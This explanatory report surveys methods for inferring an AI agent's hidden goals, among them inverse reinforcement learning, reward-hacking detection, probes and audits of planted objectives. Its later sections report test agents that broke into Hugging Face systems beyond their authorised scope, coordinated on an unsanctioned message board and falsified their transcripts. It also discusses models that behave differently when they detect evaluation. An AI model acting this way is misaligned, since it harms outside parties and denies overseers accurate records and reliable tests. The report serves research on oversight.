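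2. *Check how far to trust it.* The observer splits the pairs into five rounds and uses the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next. If the posterior widens, some of the evidence may conflict. The observer also checks which texts get very different scores from different rewards in the posterior.
3. *Use it.* The observer trains the original model on the average inferred reward and compares the result with training on the true reward.

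They measure ambiguity by the spread of the posterior, which is wide if many different weights explain the replies and narrow if few do. They summarize the spread as the sum of the logarithms of the variances of the weights. For Llama 3.2 1B, this sum was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five. The drop adds up small changes across many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers with which this model represents a text, the range for a typical weight became about 16% narrower.

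A more serious difficulty is easy to see with the purchasing agent, whose records determine only the sum of the weights of B's four features. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by treating the weights as independent, so a higher weight on one feature cannot offset a lower weight on another. With 400 orders and a starting standard deviation of 1 for each weight, the approximation would put each weight's standard deviation at about 0.10, when the correct figure is 0.87. With more orders, the approximate figure would approach zero while the correct one stayed at 0.87. The measured spread can therefore shrink even when the company has learned nothing more about which feature the agent cares about.

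The third stage gives better evidence. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the reward from the first round, learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is *reward hacking*, or earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring. With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. A simple accuracy check would have done little to reveal the problem, because the reward inferred in a single round ranked the trained model's reply first in 76.0% of pairs, compared with 75.2% for the reward inferred over five rounds.

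Bou and colleagues also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether the audit would detect them. Disagreement among the posterior's rewards about a reply separated the marked cases from the others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance. The paper reports that this disagreement has a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training texts. The formula nearly guarantees a correlation this high, because when a score is a weighted sum with independent weights, its variance is a kind of squared distance from the average text. A company can use the disagreement to find where its inference doesn't apply, such as in situations that never arose in the agent's records, but not to confirm that the inference is right elsewhere.

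### Inferring a reward from the shift between two models

The contrastive IRL method in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) comes closest to calculating a residual reward. It assumes that an observer can collect replies from a baseline model and from the same model after RLHF, but has no access to the reward model or the training records. The method uses the formula for a model trained away from a reference model, with the model before RLHF as the reference. The reward for a reply is then the logarithm of its probability under the RLHF model divided by its probability under the baseline, plus a constant for each prompt that comes from making the probabilities add to 1.

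Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Beigi and colleagues avoid it by turning the problem into a guessing game:

1. For each prompt, collect one reply from the trained model and four from the baseline.
2. Have a neural network give each reply a score, R.
3. Calculate the probability that reply i is the one from the trained model, exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ), where the sum runs over all five replies.
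4. Adjust the network to raise this probability for the reply that really did come from the trained model, and repeat with other prompts.

The quantity that the network minimizes is the *softmax loss*:

loss = −ln [exp(R of the trained model's reply) / Σ exp(Rⱼ)]

Neither Z nor the baseline's probabilities appear in it. To see why, suppose reply i came from the trained model and the other four from the baseline. The probability of getting these five replies in this way is the trained model's probability of i times the baseline's probabilities of the others. Replacing the trained model's probability with the baseline's probability of i times exp(Rᵢ) / Z gives

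exp(Rᵢ) × (the baseline's probabilities of all five replies, multiplied together) / Z

Everything after exp(Rᵢ) is the same whichever reply came from the trained model, so it cancels when we compare the five possibilities.

To check this with the purchasing agent, suppose the company takes one order from its agent and one from an agent known to care only about the bonus, and shuffles them. One order is for B and the other is for A. The odds that the order for B came from the observed agent are (0.6 × 0.731) to (0.4 × 0.269), or 4.08 to 1. The logarithm of 4.08 is 1.405, which is the extra reward for B. The bonus cancels out because both agents respond to it. A company with such a baseline agent could therefore use this loss to estimate a residual reward directly. In the experiments, though, the baseline was the model before RLHF, so the inferred reward includes the incentive.

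Beigi and colleagues prove that the only ambiguity left in the recovered reward is a constant for each prompt. This is far less than in the purchasing agent's job with delayed approval checks, because the method treats a reply as one choice with no later consequences, so wanting an act is the same as wanting its result. In practice, the scale of the reward also remains unknown, because doubling both the reward and the penalty would produce the same trained model.

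They accept that the recovered reward may not be the one used in training. They ask only that it faithfully explain the change in behavior and support stable conclusions about which features of a reply the training favored.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on five reward models in turn and compared each inferred reward with the real one. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.89, and the introduction gives that figure as the minimum, but the detailed results show that it is the highest of the five. The rank correlations run from 0.81 to 0.89 and average about 0.86. The inferred and real rewards agreed on which of two replies was better in 84% to 88% of cases. The best correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, but neither 100,000 pairs nor a larger network improved it further. The researchers suggest that the limit by then was the information in the replies.

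The researchers also trained the baseline model from scratch on each inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's replies to those of the original trained model 46% to 49% of the time, so the two were hard to tell apart. A statistical measure of the difference between models showed a clearer gap. In a comparison of several methods, the difference from the original trained model was 0.046 for the baseline and 0.024 for the retrained model, so retraining closed only about half of the gap. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without building a separate reward, came closer, at 0.018. Unlike DPO, contrastive IRL produces a separate reward that people can analyze.

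### What the score is made of

The network's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by fixed weights and adds the results. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person, so Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Since the last step is a weighted sum, the reward becomes one too:

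reward ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

Here f is how strongly a feature is present in a reply, and ω is the number of points the feature adds or subtracts. GPT-4o names each feature by describing what the 100 passages that activate it most have in common.

To find the features behind reward hacking, they need about 100 to 500 examples of replies that score well despite bad behavior. For each feature, they take the average number of points it adds to these replies, subtract its usual average, and divide by its usual standard deviation. They flag a feature if it adds points to the hacked replies and the result is above 2.

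In a model that wrote needlessly long answers, the method flagged 22 features, including elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In a model that refused too often, it flagged 19, including stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety. The total points from the flagged features then served as a detector of hacked replies. The table compares this detector's AUC on a mixture of hacked and ordinary replies with the AUC of the real reward model's score and of a simple rule for each problem, such as a length limit.

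| Kind of reward hacking | Real reward model's score | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed copy of a better reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Needlessly long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The abstract claims a precision above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten flagged replies are really hacked. The detailed results don't support this as a general claim, since the average precision across possible thresholds is 0.78 to 0.84.

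These scores measure how well the method recognizes a problem that somebody has already described to it. Beigi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since collecting the examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. A company that suspects a goal but doesn't know which one has no examples to supply, so it would get the list of features and their points without knowing which to worry about. But it knows its own incentives, so it could start with the features whose points those incentives don't explain.

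They then retrained the models, penalizing the flagged features in replies. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This shows that the features correspond to the behavior their names suggest. It is weaker evidence that the features caused the original behavior, because penalizing stock refusals would reduce refusals whatever their cause.

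### Objectives in plain words

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, also from February, describe the reward in sentences. Their method, Obj-Disco, adds one objective at a time, each chosen to explain the part of the reward that the earlier ones miss. It uses snapshots of the language model saved during training, and works in a loop:

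1. Predict the reward of each reply from the objectives found so far, and calculate what is left over.
2. Take the prompts where most is left over, show a language model how the replies to them changed during training, and ask it what trend it sees.
3. Turn each suggested trend into an objective, have a language model score replies on it from 0 to 1, and select the objective that leaves the least unexplained.
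4. Keep the objective if several other models score it similarly and if its average score follows a simple curve over the course of training.

Obj-Disco's residual is the unexplained part of a reward score, whereas the company wants to explain the residual in an agent's behavior. Obj-Disco needs the real reward scores, so it explains a known reward and doesn't infer an unknown one from behavior. It would be most useful to the company for checking its incentives. It could reveal that a metric rewards something nobody intended, such as the forgotten deduction for late delivery, before that mistake looks like a private goal of the agent.

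Chen and colleagues tested reward recovery on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. In some tests the true reward was a mixture of three objectives they had written, and in others it came from a reward model, usually one already in public use. They trained new models on the discovered objectives, and these earned more than 90% as much true reward as models trained on it directly. The comparison doesn't subtract what the models earned before training, so some of the 90% may not be due to the training. People could only partly recognize the objectives. Given example replies and four possible objectives, they picked the right one 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

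The most interesting result concerns a public reward model for helpfulness. In 59% of 34 runs, Obj-Disco found an objective that a language-model judge classed as misaligned, such as greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts. A fixed list of 15 objectives written in advance caught a problem in 44% of runs, and asking a language model to propose objectives from a random sample caught none. A single run of Obj-Disco would still miss the problem about two times in five.

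In their helpfulness test, Bou and colleagues used a reward model of that name as the true reward. If that model favors permissiveness, a perfect recovery would have included the preference, and an auditor who compared only the scores would have counted the result as a success.

Adding objectives one at a time also hides ambiguity. In the original purchase records, B's four features always occur together, so if a language model suggested "prefers fast delivery" first, that objective would account for all 1.405 points. With nothing left to explain, the loop would not be prompted to test whether approvals matter.

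### From single replies to a job

In all five studies, the researchers had chosen the true reward or could calculate it. None of them gave a model a known incentive and a separate private goal, then tried to recover only the goal, as the company must. The estimates of preferences from games and medical decisions involved competing aims, but the prompts for the games stated the priorities, and the medical decisions had no known true preferences to check the estimates against.

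Recovering the reward used in training also doesn't show that the model has adopted it as a goal. An inferred reward for non-toxic text describes how the model's replies changed. A model with the goal of avoiding toxicity and one that has only lost the habit of writing toxic text could show the same change. They would differ only in situations where avoiding toxic text required some effort or planning.

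Most of the data consist of single replies, and those in *The Alignment Auditor* were about 20 tokens long. A purchasing job involves many actions, each of which changes what the agent can do next. A company could apply contrastive IRL to whole runs of the job by having the network score complete records instead of replies. But the scores would not distinguish between an agent that likes ordering from B and one that wants weeks without approval checks, because both would get the same total reward from any run, apart from the first and last weeks. Collecting the data could also be expensive, since the best results took 50,000 pairs, which would mean at least 100,000 complete runs of the job.

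In later work, *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (March 2026) applies a kind of contrastive IRL to records of agents doing business tasks. It simplifies the tasks to a limited number of states and actions, then looks for a reward that explains why some runs rank above others. The aim is to improve the agents, so the reward describes what makes a run good rather than what the agent was trying to achieve.

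*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark from May, has a suitable setting but does not infer a reward. It gives agents workplace-like tasks in which the surroundings create a temptation to take a shortcut, through a deadline, a slow official procedure, or a log that reveals the shortcut, and the prompt never suggests taking it. In one pair of versions, the agent has permission to take the shortcut in both, but the shortcut is useful in only one. If the agent takes it more often in that version, usefulness must be part of the reason, because the permission is the same. A company would need comparisons like this to fit a reward, for the same reason that it needs suppliers with some of B's features but not others.

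The theory is also incomplete. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) calls it an open question when behavior is enough to identify a hidden reward, and how much harder this becomes when conditions change. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything relevant and controls the environment, and if the agent pursues its goal perfectly and keeps the same goal in new settings. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

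## What other evidence can decide between goals that fit equally well?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the tasks did not authorize an attack on anyone outside the test. Two goals seemed to fit what the agents did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that they broke in to steal solutions for the benchmark. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they mainly seemed to want to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

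### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had left for one another on a message board OpenAI never meant them to have. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

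Much of the case for METR's reading rests on the agents already being able to compute the flags. Each task asked an agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, that weakness can't be exploited, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours, they worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But the paper that introduced the benchmark had led them to believe that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained without exploiting the specified weakness. A stolen flag was therefore of no use to them, and an impossible task has no genuine solution to steal, but information about the scorer still seemed useful.

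Some of their choices also fit this reading better. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the computed flag because they expected the scorer to search each transcript for the flag's first appearance. An agent that only wanted the answer would have had no reason to avoid seeing it. One of the main coordinators hoped the attack would lead to the systems that ran the tasks, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

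METR also had a language model label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
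| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task targets | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost every agent had both disputed motives. When the model had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR considers the two hard to separate, since an agent might want other agents' transcripts for reasons other than copying a solution. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

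METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced them, also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The other agents were copies of a research model that METR could not query, so the investigators could not run the most informative experiment, which would be to change one belief and see what the agents did. OpenAI's version of the benchmark never checked transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed. If the agents had been told this, one that wanted only a passing score would have submitted its flag and stopped. An agent that attacked Hugging Face anyway would have had some other reason.

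If METR is right, a known incentive and a false belief explain much of the attack. Whether any of it remains unexplained depends on whether the incentive is taken to be the score or the instructions. The attack was a misguided attempt to earn the score, but the instructions explain none of it, and many agents wrote that they knew it was out of scope.

The score does not explain why some agents sacrificed their own runs to gather information for the others. How much this reveals about their goals depends on what they gave up. Many believed they had already seen the forbidden flag and would fail anyway. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". If an agent gives up almost nothing, its sacrifice shows only that it gave the others' success some weight. Another agent, which had come up with one type of experiment, removed its version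 minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its own task was too high. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the help may have been a trained habit. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

### Predicting behavior in new situations

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test AI agents by changing the agents' surroundings. They start from two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Nobody could tell the two apart by the result. In their example from simulated robots, simple controllers that ignored the robot's sensors did about as well on standard benchmarks as controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse and the simple ones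 kept working.

A new situation can also separate two goals if they predict different behavior there. In the earlier comparisons, the purchasing agent put a weight of 1.10 on skipping approvals. Suppose the company moves it to booking travel, where it chooses between two equally good fares, one of which needs no sign-off. If the same weight applies and β is 1, the agent should pick the fare without sign-off 75% of the time. If it cares only about speed, it should pick that fare half the time. If it picks that fare in 15 of 20 bookings, the record is about 14 times as probable under the goal that includes skipping approvals as under the goal of speed alone.

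If the agent picks each fare half the time, the company learns less. The result would rule out a general dislike of oversight, but it wouldn't show what the agent wanted in its old job. The agent may never have wanted to avoid approvals, or it may want to avoid them only when buying parts.

An agent's training may help predict which of its goals will carry over to new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. A network that reliably reaches red crosses may be seeking red things, crosses, or only red crosses, and its behavior in training fits all three.

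Brown and Young trained 108 agents. Twelve learned to pursue one object, and the other 96 went through a second stage of training with another goal. They then tested each agent in 276 kinds of new maze, one for every pair of 24 objects, including a color and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. They recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 mazes of each kind.

The training did not require these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed Boltzmann choice between them. Under that assumption, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. So 24 scores describe an agent's preferences over 276 pairs fairly well.

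These preferences depended on all of an agent's training. Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, even when those features were not part of the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and valued the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model that has only a few hidden values, which training adjusts to make the agent more likely to pursue its current goal. They show that these adjustments resemble moving, at each stage, to the nearest set of values that satisfies the new goal. A simplified version, in which an object is worth the sum of its color's value and its shape's value, reproduces the pattern:

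1. Training on a red cross has to bring the object's value up to 2. Starting from zero, the smallest change gives 1 to red and 1 to cross.
2. Training on a red ring then has to bring that object up to 2. Red already contributes 1, so the smallest change adds 0.5 to red and 0.5 to ring.
3. The agent now values red at 1.5, cross at 1 and ring at 0.5.

If offered a blue cross and a blue ring, this agent would pick the cross 62% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded rings and contained no crosses. If the two training stages had come in the opposite order, it would pick the cross 38% of the time. The real agents' preferences could also depend heavily on the order of training.

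Brown and Young report that their method accurately predicts behavior in new mazes, even for types of training they did not use to develop it. If the same holds for language models, a company should not treat an agent's most recent training as its whole incentive. An apparent private goal may be left over from an earlier stage of training and appear only when the agent meets a situation the latest stage did not include.

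Developers could use a model's training history to judge which of several goals is more likely, since they know details of it that an outside company seldom does. The evidence for this approach comes from small networks that move toward colored shapes, and a language model goes through more kinds of training.

### What the agent says about its reasons

The company could also ask the agent why it buys from B, or read the reasoning it writes before each order. An agent that wants speed could truthfully give "B delivers faster" as its reason, but an agent that wants to skip approvals could use the same reason as an excuse.

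Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, compared models' stated reasons with the effects of changing their circumstances. In one experiment, a model had to make an email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When harmless text replaced the passage about surveillance, the model never added a warning.

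The instructions don't explain the warnings, and several goals could account for them. The model mentioned ethics, the law and the investors' interests in its reasoning, often in the same run. Aditya and Gerson therefore removed the material relevant to each motive in turn. Removing the ethical material lowered the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%. Removing either the legal material or the material about protecting investors lowered it by about 10 points. Removing the material for several motives together lowered it to about 3%.

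Ethics was therefore the strongest single influence, but not the reason the model gave most often. An observer who counted stated reasons would have ranked the motives wrongly. Similarly, the medical models overstated how much weight they gave to a missed diagnosis.

Ethics also explained only part of the behavior. When the researchers changed only the recipient, the model disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model concerned only with human rights would probably have told the regulator more often. The disclosure rate seems to rise with the amount of money the recipient has at stake.

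The motives also interacted. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made no difference at first, but once the researchers had removed several other motives, it lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. If each motive simply added to the log odds, as the earlier four-feature design assumed, the same replacement would have lowered the original 65% to about 56%. A company that tested one motive at a time could therefore miss some that matter.

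Aditya and Gerson warn that it is hard to know exactly what an edit changes. For example, removing the ethical material may also make the legal risk look smaller. They recommend reading the reasoning to form hypotheses, then using such edits to test them. The reasoning can suggest possibilities that an observer would not otherwise consider. In another of their experiments, DeepSeek R1 deceived someone to stay consistent with earlier behavior that the researchers had written into its record. Fitting a reward for deception would have missed this motive.

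The July incident suggests that an agent may reason candidly even when it acts deceptively. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and they often discussed it openly in their reasoning. A search found no agents trying to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. If a developer penalized suspicious reasoning, its models might learn to write more acceptable reasoning, which would be weaker evidence of their goals.

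### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal numbers may contain information that its words and actions don't reveal. Arghal and colleagues looked for such information in GPT-OSS-20B, the same OpenAI model that picked up useless keys. They point out that goals are hard to separate from competence, and that an agent with a bad goal may behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when that serves the goal.

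They first compared the model's moves with the best possible moves in mazes of different sizes. The model made more mistakes as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favoring a direction such as left. When a door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the target every time. But when there were two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the target in 71% of runs with the useless key, compared with 76% in an identical maze without it.

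The researchers then trained *probes*, small programs that learn to read a particular fact, such as the target's position, from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's internal activity contained more of the map and longer plans before the model reasoned about its next move, and more about the immediate move afterwards.

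The model's moves were broadly consistent with its internal map. A step away from the target may be a sensible step toward where the model believes the target is. Researchers can use the map to tell whether the model has such a false belief or a different goal, which they can't tell from its behavior. The company could similarly probe what its agent believes about each supplier's delivery times, without relying on the agent to report them.

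The probes provide much less evidence about the model's goal. The prompt told the model to reach the target, so the researchers were looking for information about a goal they already knew, just as Beigi and colleagues needed known examples of reward hacking. A probe that locates the target shows that the model tracks it, but not that reaching it is the model's goal. The purchasing agent probably tracks both delivery times and approval steps, because both appear on the ordering form, so finding representations of both inside the model would not show which one drives its orders.

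Changing the agent's internal signals would give stronger evidence. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal picture of the board that affected its predictions. If the company could alter only its agent's internal signal for "no approval needed", a change in the agent's orders would show that the signal affects them. This could help even if B's speed and its lack of approvals always occur together in the real world. But the company would have to be sure that it had changed only that signal, just as Aditya and Gerson have to ask what else their edits change.

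### Audits of a planted objective

None of this evidence shows how often an investigator would reach the right answer. To measure this, researchers can give a model a goal and ask others to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic taught a model about errors that lead reward models to score some unhelpful habits too highly, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. That is the reason to describe it as having an objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just a list of habits. An observer who fitted a reward to its trained behavior alone could have explained each habit separately.

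Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. Three found the objective, using searches through the training data, prompts designed to draw out odd behavior, and sparse autoencoders that picked out features inside the model. The fourth team, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

With only four teams and one model, the result does not give a success rate for audits. It does suggest that access matters, which is relevant to a company that rents its agent from a developer and sees only what the agent writes and does. The conditions also favored the teams, because the planted objective came from training documents that described it, and anyone who searched the data could find traces of it. A goal that emerged by accident might leave no such traces. Every team examined a model with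 a hidden objective, so the exercise can't show how often an audit would raise a false alarm about a model without one, which also matters to a company deciding whether to trust its agent.

### When behavior depends on being tested

An agent may be able to recognize the conditions of an experiment, interview or audit. Santos-Grueiro argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (February 2026) that if it can, no finite set of behavioral tests can identify its goal.

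In his notation, θ is a hypothesis about what governs the agent's behavior, such as a particular reward. The agent's policy is π_θ(a | h, z), where a is the action, h is everything that has happened in the interaction so far, and z is a signal that carries some information about whether this is a test. The signal could be the style of a prompt or an unusually tidy set of files. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable if they give every possible test result the same probability. The reasoning is as follows:

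1. Take an agent with a goal that the company would approve of, which behaves well in every test.
2. Imagine another agent that behaves identically whenever the signal indicates a test and pursues a different goal otherwise.
3. If that signal accompanies every test, the two agents produce the same results with the same probabilities.
4. No analysis of the results can then tell them apart, and repeating the tests does not help.

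Good behavior in tests therefore shows only that the agent is one of the agents that behave well in tests. The observer here has seen only part of the agent's behavior, whereas in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem the observer knows everything the agent would do and still can't infer its goal.

The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The tests cover a limited set of situations.
- The agent receives a signal about whether it is in a test, and its behavior can depend on that signal.
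- The possible agents include ones that behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.
- The evaluator sees only what the agent does in the tests, not what goes on inside it.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether such agents are possible by training a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B, to comply when a prompt made clear that it was an evaluation. The model behaved differently when a prompt conveyed this less directly. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not that it often does so by accident. Dependence on the signal also does not imply a hidden goal. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes an agent that uses the signal to serve different objectives from one that is merely fragile and responds to superficial features of tests, but the two behave the same within the tests.

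An agent that recognizes tests imperfectly is easier to catch. Suppose the purchasing agent follows its bonus whenever it thinks it is in a test, buying from B 27% of the time, but otherwise buys from B 60% of the time. If it recognizes 90% of tests, it will buy from B in about 30% of them. The company would need about 1,400 test orders to reliably distinguish that rate from 27%. If the agent recognizes every test, no number of orders would be enough. With enough orders, tests can distinguish the two hypotheses unless the behavior that separates them depends on signals that never occur in tests.

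The evaluator can also use records of the agent's real work, which relaxes the assumption that it sees the agent only in tests. In the example, the company would discover the 60% by looking at its ordinary purchases. Tests built from real orders would also help, because they would contain fewer clues that they are tests. But the agent may be able to tell which of its work the company monitors, and the same argument would then apply to unmonitored work. Records also can't cover situations that have not come up yet, such as the agent's first chance to approve its own orders.

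A company should also check that its records are accurate. In the July incident, agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and developed ways to falsify them. METR found successful falsifications in at least 96 transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out that it had missed others.

Noticing a test does not always change what a model does. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the investor email might be a test, but it warned investors at nearly the same rate in those runs as in the others. Aditya and Gerson suggest that it noticed the situation was artificial without working out what they were measuring, so it had no clear way to adapt. This comparison would miss runs in which a model noticed a test but didn't write that it had.

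Evidence about an agent's goal can also come from its internal activity. Two agents that act identically in every test may still differ internally, and one may have an internal signal for "this is a test" that changes its choices. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying an agent's goal would require this kind of information, beyond its inputs and outputs. But the company would have to learn what the internal signals mean from cases where it already knows the truth, and most of those come from tests. If the agent's internal activity also differs between tests and real work, a probe trained on tests may give wrong results during real work.
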